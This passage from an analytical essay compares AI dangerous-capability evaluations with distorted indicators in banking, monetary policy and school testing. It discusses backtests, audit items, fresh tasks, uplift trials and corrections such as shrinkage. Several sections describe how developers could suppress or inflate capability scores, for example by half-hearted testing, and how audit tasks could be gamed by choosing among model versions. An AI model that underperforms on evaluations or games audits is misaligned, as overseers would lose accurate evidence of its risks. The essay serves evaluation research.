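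The score also depends on how hard the testers try to get the best out of a model. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to make a piece of code run faster, its best speedup was 190 times with the company's standard set of supporting tools and 427 times with an experimental set. Anthropic equates a speedup of 200 times with about 8 hours of human work and one of 300 times with about 40 hours. Both results were above its threshold of 100, but the model would have passed a threshold of 300 only with the experimental set. Testers can also get a low score by stopping early, or by testing a version that refuses dangerous requests when a criminal might find a way round the refusals. Anthropic says it checked for refusals in its hacking tests and found that they had not reduced the model's performance.

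The German banks that set their own capital requirements are the closest precedent, since AI developers run many of the tests that determine their own safeguards. But Behn and colleagues could compare two banks' estimates for the same firm, and the AI cases include no similar comparison. These cases show that a developer could get a low score without making the model safer, but not that any developer has done so deliberately.

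A low score can also be accurate. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic kept the model weaker at hacking partly by avoiding relevant training. If the model really is worse at hacking, the pressure for a low score has reduced the danger, and the mapping should give a lower harm estimate. That estimate would be too low only if criminals could easily restore the missing skill, for example with extra training.

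When a model exceeds a threshold, the developer still has to decide what the result means. On another set of research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124 against a threshold of 0.6, and it passed most of the thresholds in a third set. Anthropic published these results but stopped using the third set, because high scores could no longer rule anything out. Instead, Anthropic relied on its experience with the model, which still failed at many real tasks that an entry-level researcher would find straightforward.

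The British government similarly discounted £M3 when the measure overshot its target in 1980, and the later fall in inflation supported that decision. The rating agency in Griffin and Tang's study also overrode its own model, but later downgrades suggested the model had been right. An outsider who saw only the decision to set the indicator aside could not have told these cases apart.

Developers do not always want to appear safe, because a reputation for dangerous hacking ability can be good advertising, especially to companies that want help finding flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who accused Anthropic of exaggerating how dangerous Mythos Preview was, partly because GPT-5.5 had done about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. Whether a developer has reason to raise or lower a score therefore depends on what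 it stands to gain from the result. A risk model that uses a coding benchmark for one step of an attack and a dangerous-capability test for another could overestimate the first and underestimate the second, so its final figure could be wrong in either direction.

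## Detecting that a mapping has broken, and what can be detected for AI

If a harm estimate can be wrong in either direction, somebody has to check it. The most direct check is a backtest, which compares a model's past predictions with what happened. Banks can do this routinely because they have plenty of outcomes. AI researchers have very few, so they rely more on indirect checks, such as a second test or a search for odd patterns in the answers.

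### Backtests

The Basle Committee of banking supervisors set out a standard backtest in its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996). Each day, a bank that trades shares, bonds or currencies estimates a figure that its losses by the next day should exceed only 1% of the time. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. Every quarter the bank counts its exceptions over the past year, about 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce two or three.

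The number of exceptions determines which of three zones the bank falls in. The last three columns give the chance of each zone for a given true rate of exceptions.

| Zone | Exceptions in a year | Consequence | 1% of days (accurate) | 2% of days | 3% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | None | 89% | 44% | 13% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 13–28% more capital, unless the bank can justify its model | 11% | 53% | 65% |
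| Red | 10 or more | A third more capital | Under 0.1% | 3% | 22% |

A bank that suffers large losses twice as often as it claims still has a 44% chance of a clean result. A stricter limit would catch more of these banks but would also penalise more banks whose models are accurate, so the Committee rejected a single limit. In the yellow zone, the bank has to show that its model is sound, for example by breaking down the results by trading unit or tracing the losses to bad luck. The current Bank for International Settlements (BIS) rules use the same counts.

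The Committee also had to decide what to count as an outcome. A bank's daily profit includes fees, which can hide losses that the model should have predicted. It therefore urged banks to also calculate what they would have made or lost if they had left their positions unchanged overnight. A backtest for AI would have a similar problem. If companies improve their defences, attacks may do little damage even when a mapping underestimates how much a model helps the attackers.

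Banks get a new result every trading day, but mortgage lenders have to wait years, and they need many loans. The usual approximation for the number of cases is

cases needed = [(1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) ÷ (q − p)]²

where p is the predicted rate and q the true one. The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the error. The table applies the formula to several pairs of rates.

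| Predicted rate | True rate | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 16% | about 440 |
| 5% | 8% | about 380 |
| 1% | 2% | about 800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 8,000 |

The number of events matters more than the number of cases. In each of the last two rows, the mapping predicts about 8 events and about 16 occur.

The first row matches the subprime loans of 2001 in Rajan and colleagues' study. They had far more than 440 loans, so the delay was a bigger obstacle than the sample size. Their model predicted defaults within two years, so the full result for 2001 was not available until the end of 2003, and the result for 2005, when the error was much larger, not until the end of 2007. By then lenders had made all the loans of 2006, which did much worse. An analyst could have reacted sooner by counting payments missed in the first few months, but would also have needed a prediction of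 that count.

The formula also assumes that defaults are independent. In the earlier example of boom-town mortgages, the correlation between any two loans was 0.04. An analyst can learn no more about the average default rate from one year of these loans, however many there are, than from 25 independent loans (1 ÷ 0.04), because the same slump affects them all. Data from more years or from separate housing markets would help.

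For AI, testing a mapping would sometimes take only a few cases. In SaferAI's pilot, experts put a criminal group's chance of creating working malware at 25% without a model and at about 35% with one that could solve the middle task. Distinguishing those two rates would take about 125 independent attempts. For the hardest task, one group of experts said 38% and the other 70–75%, and about a dozen attempts would show which was nearer the truth. But an analyst would also have to know about the attempts that failed and which model each criminal group had used, and criminals don't report either.

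Incident records therefore mostly list successes without the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a success rate. They can still show that an estimate is too low. If a mapping implies one attack per year and investigators confirm ten in a year, the mapping is wrong. An empty record is much weaker evidence, because 100 independent attempts with no success are still compatible with a success rate of almost 3%. For catastrophes, even a complete record would reveal the error too late. If a mapping predicts one per decade and the true rate is two, it would take 80 years to reach the eight predicted events used in the calculation.

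Records of smaller incidents could help estimate other parts of a risk model, such as how many groups attempt an attack and how much damage a successful attack does. Analysts would still have to distinguish a rise in attacks from a rise in reporting.

Banks have a milder form of this problem with loans to governments and other banks, which rarely default. The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) accepts that backtests of such loans may not provide strong evidence, and suggests pooling records with other banks or using data from longer periods. Where outside support keeps borrowers from defaulting, a bank can treat the worst rating short of default as a default. AI developers could similarly pool their incident records and count intrusions that defenders stopped just in time. The guidance also recommends comparing a bank's ratings with expert judgement, but that would add little for a harm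 mapping, which came from experts.

### Structural breaks and the stability index

A structural-break test checks whether the mapping from an indicator to an outcome changed at a particular date. In the common version, a statistician fits the mapping once to all the data, then separately to the data before and after the date. If the separate fits reduce the errors by more than chance would explain, the mapping has changed.

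In the coaching example near the start, the slope for predicting skill from test scores fell from 0.8 to 0.44. About 20 candidates from before the coaching and 20 from after would be enough to detect the drop (with the same 5% and 80% as above), provided someone had measured their true skill. But a central bank that gets one observation a quarter would need five years to collect 20. A larger break can be detected sooner. The M3 equations failed so badly after 1971 that Goodhart was explaining the failure by 1975.

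The statistician also needs a reason for choosing the date. Someone who tries every possible date and reports the most striking one will often find a break by luck, so they have to require a larger change before concluding that the break is real. Even a convincing break date doesn't establish the cause, because other things may have changed around the same time.

Researchers can't test whether the mapping from scores to harm has broken without a series of outcomes. They can look for breaks in the scores alone, as when Britain's AI Security Institute found that models' progress on hacking tasks had sped up. But either real progress or score inflation could produce that break.

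Lenders who can't wait for defaults often use the population stability index. They divide credit scores into bands and compare the share of borrowers in each band now with the share when they built the model:

index = sum over bands of (share now − share then) × ln(share now ÷ share then)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if the shares are identical. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. Lenders can calculate it as soon as people apply, so there is no delay at all.

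In an invented example, a lender built its model when 10% of low scorers, 4% of middle scorers and 1% of high scorers defaulted.

| Borrowers | Low / middle / high scores | Index | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the lender built the model | 20% / 50% / 30% | – | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Later, with three times the risk at every score | 21% / 50% / 29% | 0.001 | 4.4% | 13.2% |
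| Later, with more high scorers and unchanged risk | 10% / 45% / 45% | 0.135 | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The index is almost zero in the case where the model has failed, and gives a mild warning in the case where it still works. It measures changes in who has which score, so it can't detect a change in what a score means. The subprime loans of 2003 to 2006 resembled the second row, since their average score hardly changed while their default rate almost tripled.

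The index would be even less useful for AI benchmarks. While models improve, their scores keep moving into higher bands, so the index would give a warning almost constantly. Once a benchmark is saturated, every leading model is in the top band and the index falls to zero, although the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

### Audit items inside the test

Comparing a test with a second measure of the same skill can reveal a broken mapping before outcomes are known, as in the comparison of state tests with NAEP, the national assessment. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) lists drawbacks of relying on a separate test. NAEP, for example, covers only three grades, is not given every year, and uses a different scale from the state tests. The paper proposes putting audit items, questions that teachers are unlikely to have prepared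 students for, inside the high-stakes test itself.

Their proposal compares two weights for each thing a pupil can do. The test weight is how much the score rises when the pupil gets slightly better at it. The inference weight is how much it matters to the conclusion people draw from the score. Scores become inflated when teachers move effort towards things with a high test weight and a low inference weight.

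Because questions about right-angled triangles on the Massachusetts test generally had whole-number answers, one test-preparation book told pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, which takes much less work than learning Pythagoras' theorem. An audit item could use a triangle whose sides are not whole numbers. Koretz and Béguin call this a style audit item, because the mathematics stays the same. A content audit item covers a topic in the course that the test usually leaves out.

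In the earlier example of a course with ten topics, moving lesson time left pupils with 59% mastery of the tested topics and 44% of the rest. If the audit items and the ordinary questions were equally hard to begin with, about 140 answers to each would be enough to detect that gap. A single school could supply that many answers, whereas NAEP can only show that there is a problem somewhere in the state.

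The main design problem is when to add the audit items. If examiners add them in the first year, they can put all the questions on one scale before anyone has been coached. But examiners don't yet know which shortcuts teachers will find, and teachers can learn to recognise the audit items too. Examiners can reduce the risk of recognition by rotating several sets.

If examiners wait two or three years before writing audit items, they can read the preparation books first and target the tricks that teachers use. But by then they no longer have an undistorted baseline. States reuse some questions to compare one year with the next, and teachers may have coached pupils on those too. The examiners would then mistake coaching for learning and conclude that the new audit items were simply hard. Inflation from the first years, often the largest, would go undetected, although the items could still show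 which schools had more of it. One solution is to give both kinds of question to pupils in another state, whose teachers have no reason to prepare for this test.

In *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) describe the first three trials, which used mathematics tests in three grades where earlier research had documented inflation. They report that many of the audit items worked as expected, despite biases that made inflation harder to find. This is encouraging, but the trials show only that the method can detect inflation where researchers already knew it existed.

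### Fresh tasks and simulated attacks

For an AI benchmark, the nearest equivalent of an audit item is a task that no model can have seen, because the testers have just written it or never published it. If a model scores 80% on a public benchmark but would score only 70% without memorised answers, about 110 fresh tasks would be enough to detect the difference. With 40 tasks, the size of Cybench, testers could reliably detect only gaps of about 17 percentage points or more.

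This works only if the fresh tasks are as hard as the public ones. To check, testers could adapt Koretz and Béguin's idea of testing pupils from another state and give both sets to older models whose training ended before the benchmark came out. If those models score equally well on both sets, a later model's lower score on the fresh tasks points to contamination. Older models may fail nearly all the hardest tasks, though, in which case testers would need another measure of difficulty, such as how long skilled people take.

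New tasks in the old format can detect memorised answers, but not narrow training. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, and the model would do well on new ones without being much better at anything else. Detecting this requires tasks that differ in form as well as content.

Realistic attack simulations, such as those run by Britain's AI Security Institute, come closer to that. Only Claude Mythos Preview got through the simulated company network, a difference from Claude Opus 4.6 that barely showed on Cybench. But a few models and simulations are not enough to work out how much an extra point on Cybench should change a harm estimate. Success in a simulation is also good publicity, which gives developers a reason to train for it, so the simulations may not stay a low-stakes check for long.

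### A laboratory trial with novices

Even a realistic simulation measures what a model can do alone, but many harm estimates are about what a person can do with the model's help. A human uplift trial measures this directly by giving some people access to AI and comparing them with a group without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The models had no safety filters to block dangerous questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing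 the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Forecast beforehand for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models did not measurably help people complete the core tasks, but very few people in either group completed them. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual approximation, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as the trial had.

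Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier on average, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the core tasks, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

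The forecasts come from biology experts and skilled general forecasters. Harm mappings are usually based on such people's judgements, so the trial is also a small backtest. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million, so the forecasters were clearly wrong about the level. A mapping can be badly wrong about absolute risk and still roughly right about uplift, or the reverse. The forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's confidence interval, but the trial was too small to settle whether they were right.

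Hong and colleagues had chosen the models for their strong results on biology benchmarks, and they suggest several reasons why those results did not carry over to the laboratory. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better for teaching manual technique. The models may have had the skills that the benchmarks measured while the participants were unable to use them, so these findings do not imply that the benchmark scores were inflated.

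A comparison with more groups could separate these possibilities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared how novices using AI, novices without it, experts, and AI models working alone performed on computer-based biology tasks. If a model does well alone but novices using it do badly, the loss occurs in the interaction between the model and the user. If the model does badly alone on new tasks that should be no harder than the benchmark, its benchmark score is probably inflated.

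Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last laboratory session and in the same month that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. They warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could enable. The trial is a baseline for newer models, and a harm mapping that relied on it would need a new trial whenever capabilities changed substantially.

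### Suspicious patterns

Other checks need only a full record of the answers, not a second test. The Chicago study of cheating teachers, by the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, combined two signs: a class's scores jumped in one year and fell back in the next, and many of its pupils gave the same run of answers, especially on hard questions they would not normally get right. A teacher who hurriedly fills in the same answers on several papers produces such a run.

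Either sign can appear by chance or for good reasons, since a class may have learned one topic unusually well. The two together are much harder to explain without cheating. Chicago later retested some classes under supervision, and scores fell sharply in those the method had marked as suspicious. But a teacher who changes a few scattered answers will probably go undetected, so the estimate of about 5% is probably too low. The method also can't detect teachers who merely drop untested topics, because their pupils' answers look normal. Detection also came late, since Jacob and Levitt worked mainly with records from earlier years.

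A run of identical answers resembles OpenAI's finding that models reproduced details of SWE-bench solutions that the task descriptions did not contain. Mistakes in some benchmarks' answer keys allow another check. A skilled model should lose marks on those questions, so one that does as well on them as on the rest has probably seen the key. A model trained on a copy of a benchmark may also assign a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a shuffled one. Testing for this requires access to those probabilities, which developers don't always provide.

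Solving the hardest tasks while failing easy ones of the same kind is also suspicious. SaferAI's methodology assumes this seldom happens, so counting the exceptions would test both the assumption and the scores. But AI models often have uneven abilities for innocent reasons, so the pattern is a reason to read the model's work, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than proof of contamination.

When a score has a cutoff, manipulation may leave too few results on one side of it and too many on the other, a pattern called bunching. Suppose about 40 pupils would normally get each score near a pass mark. If 20 pupils are one point short of the mark and 60 are exactly on it, a marker has probably raised some scores to a pass.

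A developer that wanted to avoid extra safeguards would produce the opposite pattern, with too many results just below the danger threshold. With honest testing, results close to a threshold should fall on either side about equally often. If manipulation put three quarters of them below it, an outsider would need about 23 results this close to the threshold to detect it. No single developer publishes that many for comparable tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had one result just under its threshold and another just over. Pooling results from several developers might eventually provide enough. Even then, developers usually set their own thresholds, so bunching could come from where they set them as well as from how they ran the tests.

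### Changes in how people use the number

The earliest warning about subprime loans came from lenders' interest rates. By 2000, before the large errors in default predictions began, these rates already tracked more closely the facts that investors could see. An analyst could have measured this change from the loan terms alone, without waiting for defaults.

Banking supervisors apply a related check called the use test. The Basel Committee expects a bank to use the estimates behind its capital requirement in its own decisions, such as approving loans and setting limits. If a bank calculates them only for the regulator, it has more reason to make them low than to make them accurate. Using better data for internal estimates than for the official ones is also a bad sign. Some differences are legitimate, since rules may require a calculation that doesn't suit the bank's business, but the bank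 should be able to explain them.

Nobody has tested equivalent signs at an AI developer, but the lending evidence suggests some candidates. A developer usually chooses between several versions of a model before releasing one. An auditor with records of these choices could measure how well public benchmark scores predict which version is released. If the scores become better predictors each year, other judgements, such as the opinions of staff who have worked with the model, are probably losing influence. This would correspond to lenders setting interest rates on reported facts alone.

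The equivalent of the use test would be to ask which evaluations a developer relies on for its own decisions. If its engineers trust a private set of tests but the company publishes results from different ones, the published scores deserve less confidence. An auditor could also compare the time and computing power the company spends on scoring well on tests that attract customers with what it spends on tests for dangerous capabilities. In Anthropic's test of making code run faster, experimental tools more than doubled the speedup, which shows how much that effort can matter.

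All of these signs would produce false alarms. Public scores might predict a developer's choices better because the benchmarks had improved, and a test might be kept private only to prevent contamination. Rajan and colleagues could rule out the innocent explanation for lenders because they could see later defaults. Without outcome data, a change in behaviour is better used to decide which scores to audit first than to conclude that a mapping has broken.

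### Who can run the checks

Outsiders can use published scores to calculate the stability index or look for bunching, but these are the least informative checks for AI. The more informative checks need cooperation from companies, investigators or developers. A useful backtest would require companies to report attacks, including failed ones, and investigators to find out which model the attackers used, and only governments could compel that. Forensic tests need full transcripts, and checks on behaviour need a developer's internal records, so an outside auditor would need the company's consent or a legal right of access.

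Research on audit items needed similar help. *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* (IES, 2011) records a five-year grant of about $1.56 million from the Institute of Education Sciences (IES), a US government research agency, to a Harvard team led by Koretz. New York's education department supplied pupils' answers and let the researchers try new test designs, even though the study could show that the state's own results were inflated. An AI developer would have to cooperate in the same way for outsiders to put secret tasks among the ones it already uses.

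A test validated before anything depends on it needs to be validated again once something does. Ho and Polikoff stress that evidence gathered at low stakes does not justify using a test to hold people accountable. The same applies to an audit measure, which becomes a target when a developer uses it to guide training.

A developer can spoil the audit tasks without training on them, by using them to choose which version of a model to release. Suppose it has 20 versions, each of which would solve 70% of tasks in the long run, and tests them all on the 110 fresh tasks from the earlier example. Chance alone moves each score by about 4.4 percentage points either way. If those errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 78% on average. A developer that releases this version can report 80% on the public benchmark and 78% on the audit, which hides most of the 10-point inflation that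 the audit was supposed to detect.

In practice the errors would be smaller, because all the versions attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones. Outside testers could avoid the problem by testing only the version the developer has already committed to releasing, and writing new tasks once the developer has seen the result.

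## Correcting a broken mapping, and what can be corrected for AI

An audit or a backtest can show that a mapping is wrong without providing a better one. People who rely on the mapping can refit it on newer data, change the indicator, act on a forecast of the outcome, or limit a model's influence on their decisions. If they have a good audit measure, they can also keep the distorted indicator and discount it.

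### Refitting on recent data

Refitting a model requires outcomes from after people changed their behaviour, and for subprime loans these came late. Rajan and colleagues report that in November 2007 Standard & Poor's raised its model's predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60% and made the model rely less on credit scores. Losses had already begun by then. In October the agency had cut its ratings on 1,413 US mortgage securities and said, in a statement quoted on the blog Calculated Risk (2007), that cumulative losses had risen from 0.29% to 0.69% since a review in July.

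The agency had evidence of the problem more than three years earlier. Frank Raiter, who ran its mortgage ratings until 2005, later told the US Senate that the 1996 version of the model used about 250,000 loans and the version introduced around the end of 2002 about 650,000 (Raiter, 2010, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*). His analysts then collected data on 2.8 million loans. By early 2004, their first results suggested that the model in use underestimated the risk of some subprime and Alt-A loans. Standard & Poor's adjusted that model only in March 2005 and, as far as Raiter knows, never used the one based on the larger data set.

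Raiter blames a lack of staff and computing support, and says managers refused to fund the new model in three successive budgets. An internal email from March 2005, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, suggests another reason. Its author complained that the new version could have come out months earlier if staff had not had to "massage" the subprime and Alt-A numbers.

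Raiter believes the larger model would have made the worst deals unprofitable. He has an interest in saying so, since managers had turned down his requests. The loans collected by early 2004 also came from years when house prices did not fall nationally, so a model fitted to them would probably still have failed to predict much of what happened to the 2006 loans.

Rajan and colleagues' own refits give an idea of how much newer data can achieve. Even after refitting on all earlier loans, their model predicted a default rate of about 18% for 2006, against an actual rate of 33%. Raising that prediction by a further 60%, the size of Standard & Poor's revision, would give 29%. (This is only a guide to scale, because the agency used a different model and applied the increase to one kind of loan.)

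They also warn that a longer record can make the estimate worse, because the older loans come from a time when lenders behaved differently. Pooling old and new data helped in the earlier gaming example, but that was because people kept responding to the rule in the same way. Rajan and colleagues advise being extra conservative about default risk until enough new outcomes have arrived.

### Changing the indicator

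A central bank that no longer trusts one measure of money can try another, as the Federal Reserve did when it moved from M1 to M2. But the replacements did not stay reliable either. The Congressional Research Service (2006), which advises the US Congress, found that M1, M2 and M3 all lacked a consistent link with the economy between 1990 and 2005.

Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke reviewed this history in a speech, *Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy at the Federal Reserve* (2006). He thought it unwise to rely heavily on measures of money but said that money growth might still contain important information. Robb's news report, *Money Growth Plays Small Role In Fed Policy*, describes the Federal Reserve as paying some attention to the figures. Bernanke therefore favoured giving money growth a small weight instead of looking for a perfect replacement.

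A new indicator also needs its own mapping, and that mapping may soon fail too if the same people have the same reasons to influence the indicator.

### Acting on a forecast of the outcome

Britain and many other countries replaced their money targets with inflation targets. But a central bank can't control inflation directly. In a conference commentary, Svensson (1996) gives reasons that include delays before policy takes effect, unexpected changes in supply and demand, and uncertainty about which model of the economy is right. He proposes treating the bank's own inflation forecast as an intermediate target, and *Inflation Forecast Targeting* (Svensson, 1996) sets out this solution in full.

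Suppose a central bank wants inflation of 2%, forecasts 3% in two years, and believes that each percentage point on interest rates lowers inflation by half a point over that period. It should raise rates by two points. If it also wants to protect jobs, it can aim to bring inflation back to 2% more slowly.

A central bank's inflation forecast can draw on money growth, wages, exchange rates and any other indicator that has proved useful. When one of these stops predicting inflation, the bank gives it less weight and keeps the same target. The British government could not do this with £M3 in 1980 because it had promised to control £M3 itself. Ignoring the number would have meant visibly abandoning its strategy.

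Svensson concludes that targeting money growth generally makes inflation more variable than targeting inflation does. Svensson and Woodford (2004), in *Implementing Optimal Policy through Inflation-Forecast Targeting*, add that inflation targets had proved effective at initially lowering inflation in several countries. Svensson was a leading advocate of inflation targeting, and a fall in inflation after a country adopts a target could have other causes too.

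A central bank might also be tempted to publish a flattering forecast, as the German banks reported flattering estimates of default. But statisticians publish inflation figures every month, which restrains the bank because anyone can compare an old forecast with the result. This remedy works only when outcomes arrive often and the forecaster does not control them.

### A floor under the model

Bank regulators now limit how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own risk models. The requirement is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, weighted by risk). Under the Basel output floor, a bank that uses its own models must set this total to at least 72.5% of what the standard rules would give.

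The floor can offset only some of the distortion in a bank's risk estimates. A hypothetical bank might need €100 million of capital under the standard rules and €90 million if it estimated its risks honestly. In the German study, distorted estimates reduced capital requirements by 12.5% to 17.5%. A distortion of that size would cut this bank's requirement to €74–79 million, and the floor would not change it. If honest estimates gave €80 million, the distorted ones would give €66–70 million, and the floor would raise this to €72.5 million.

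The floor therefore limits the error without removing it, and it needs no data on defaults. A bank at the floor gains nothing from understating a borrower's risk. The drawback is that it also gains nothing from choosing safer borrowers within a standard category, which was the weakness of Basel I.

### Discounting a distorted test

The most detailed research on how to keep using a distorted indicator concerns American schools. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) examines state tests and NAEP, which can disagree and are each flawed in a different way.

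State tests cover nearly every pupil, so they measure a state's average score precisely, but that score tends to rise too fast. NAEP typically tests only about 1,750 pupils for each state, grade and subject, so chance has a large effect on its two-year gains. Since 2015 only 38% of the variation in states' reported NAEP gains has reflected real differences between them. The figure for the state tests was 99%, though it excludes some errors that are hard to measure.

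Reardon and colleagues paired the two tests' gains for the same state, grade, subject and two-year period. They could use a pair only if the state had kept the same test and pass marks. Many states replaced their tests between 2013 and 2015, so 26 of a possible 204 pairs from that period were usable. They also excluded 2019 to 2022, a three-year gap that included the pandemic. That left 628 pairs since 2009, 327 of them from 2015 or later.

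The state tests overstated two-year gains on NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations on average. The correlation between the true gains on the two tests was 0.47 since 2009 and 0.61 since 2015. An official could subtract the 0.05, but that would correct only the level. Because the correlation is well below 1, a state with an unusually large gain on its own test usually has a much more ordinary gain on NAEP. The correction therefore also has to change the slope:

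predicted NAEP gain = average NAEP gain + slope × (state gain − average state gain)

slope = covariance of the two true gains ÷ variance of reported state gains.

The covariance measures how much the two gains rise and fall together. The formula is an example of shrinkage, which pulls an estimate towards an average in proportion to how unreliable the evidence is. It has the same form as the rule for predicting skill from a test score in the first worked example.

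For the period since 2015, the covariance is 0.00168 and the variance of reported state gains is about 0.0075, so the slope is about 0.22. The average gain was 0.041 on the state tests and −0.008 on NAEP. If a state reports a gain of 0.10, the prediction is

−0.008 + 0.22 × (0.10 − 0.041) = 0.005.

This formula removes almost the whole gain, while subtracting only the average overstatement would have left 0.051. Under the formula, a state has to report a gain of nearly 0.08 before its predicted gain on NAEP is above zero.

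The next table gives the typical error of five ways of estimating a state's true NAEP gain since 2015, in standard deviations. (The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.)

| Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|
| State gain as reported | 0.087 |
| State gain minus the average overstatement | 0.072 |
| NAEP gain as reported | 0.046 |
| State gain after shrinkage | 0.025 |
| Both gains combined, after shrinkage | 0.022 |

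Scores on the distorted test, once suitably discounted, give a better estimate than scores on the undistorted test taken at face value. They can also fill in years when NAEP is not given.

Much of this improvement comes from the shrinkage rather than the state test. True NAEP gains varied little between states, with a standard deviation of about 0.032, so predicting −0.008 for every state, without using either test, would have given a typical error of 0.032. That is lower than NAEP's 0.046. Using the state test reduces the error from 0.032 to 0.025. The same formulas give about 0.025 for NAEP alone with shrinkage. The state test was therefore roughly as informative as NAEP about the trend NAEP is meant to measure, which is impressive given that teachers have strong reasons to prepare students for the state test.

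The correction does not depend on knowing why the two tests disagree. When Reardon and colleagues allowed for larger errors in how states link one year's scores to the next, the correlation between the true gains rose from 0.61 to as much as 0.87. The predictions and their errors stayed the same, because the formula uses the total variation in reported state gains, whatever its source.

### Why the regime has to be stable

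Shrinkage uses averages and a slope from the past, so it works only while they continue to hold. Reardon and colleagues tested this by fitting the model to two periods and predicting the third. The predictions typically differed from the reported NAEP gains by 0.041 for 2022–24, 0.046 for 2015–17 and 0.064 for 2017–19. These differences include NAEP's own noise of 0.04 to 0.05, so the first two are about as small as anyone could expect. Removing the noise for 2017–19 leaves an error of about 0.05, twice the figure in the table.

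The relation between the tests also varied over the longer record. State tests did not overstate gains in 2011–13 but overstated them by 0.085 in 2013–15. The correlation ranged from 0.21 to 0.76. The lowest correlation and the largest overstatement both come from the period with only 26 pairs, so they may be partly due to chance.

A formula fitted to ordinary years can fail when conditions change suddenly, as they did in the pandemic. Between 2019 and 2022, average scores fell by 0.154 on the state tests and 0.126 on NAEP. From the state decline, the formula would have predicted a drop of only about 0.05 on NAEP. The unadjusted state result was much closer. The interval was three years instead of two, but NAEP had moved so little in the preceding years that the extra year explains little of the error. Shrinkage discounts most of an extreme result, which is a mistake when the change is real.

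### Too few audited models

To use this method for AI, researchers would need many models with both a benchmark score and an audit result, such as a score on fresh tasks or a realistic attack simulation. Murray and colleagues placed three models on their curve by benchmark performance alone. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, both discussed earlier, each have a Cybench score and a result on the simulated company network. But a straight line fits any two points perfectly, so two models aren't enough to estimate how far off a prediction for a third might be.

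Even ten models would be too few. If the correlation across ten pairs were 0.6, the 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the benchmark might be excellent or useless. With 327 pairs, the interval would be 0.53 to 0.67. Leading models can also saturate a benchmark within months of its adoption, which may not leave researchers enough time to collect the pairs. If developers change how they train their models, the older pairs may no longer apply, just as loans from the 1990s were a poor guide for lenders in 2006.

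An invented adjustment to SaferAI's pilot estimate shows how much depends on the missing slope. The experts' estimate for a model that had saturated Cybench was 40–65%, which has a midpoint of 52.5%. Shrinking this towards 25%, the starting figure for criminals without a model, gives

adjusted estimate = 25% + slope × (52.5% − 25%).

A slope of 0.6 gives 41.5%, and a slope of 0.22 gives 31%. The first slope is arbitrary and the second comes from school tests, so neither result is an estimate for AI, but the choice of slope matters a lot. At 31%, a model that had mastered Cybench would seem no more useful to criminals than the leading models of early 2025, which the experts put at 30–35%. If the rest of the attack scenario stayed the same, expected damage would be about 21% lower with the first slope and 41% lower with the second.

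The calculation also shrinks towards a different value than the schools formula does. Reardon and colleagues used the average NAEP gain across states, so the equivalent for AI would be the average audited result across comparable models. The calculation instead uses 25%, the success rate of a group with no model. If most leading models give criminals real help, this makes the estimate too low.

Even a well-measured slope would correct only for a benchmark that exaggerates skill. It would not test whether the experts were right about what criminals could do with that skill.

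### Scores that are too low

Shrinkage lowers an above-average score, which is the wrong correction if the score understates what a model can do. Suppose a model can solve Frog WAF, the hardest task in the pilot, for which the average estimate was 58%. The developer tests it half-heartedly and reports that it can solve nothing harder than Unbreakable, for which the average estimate was 35%. With a slope of 0.6, shrinking 35% towards 25% gives 31%, which increases the error from 23 to 27 percentage points.

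Audits could show that reported scores are usually too low, in which case the average correction would raise them. But a developer that suppressed its benchmark score might do the same on the audit, unless outsiders ran it. If some developers inflate their scores and others suppress them, a correction based on the average will be wrong for both groups.

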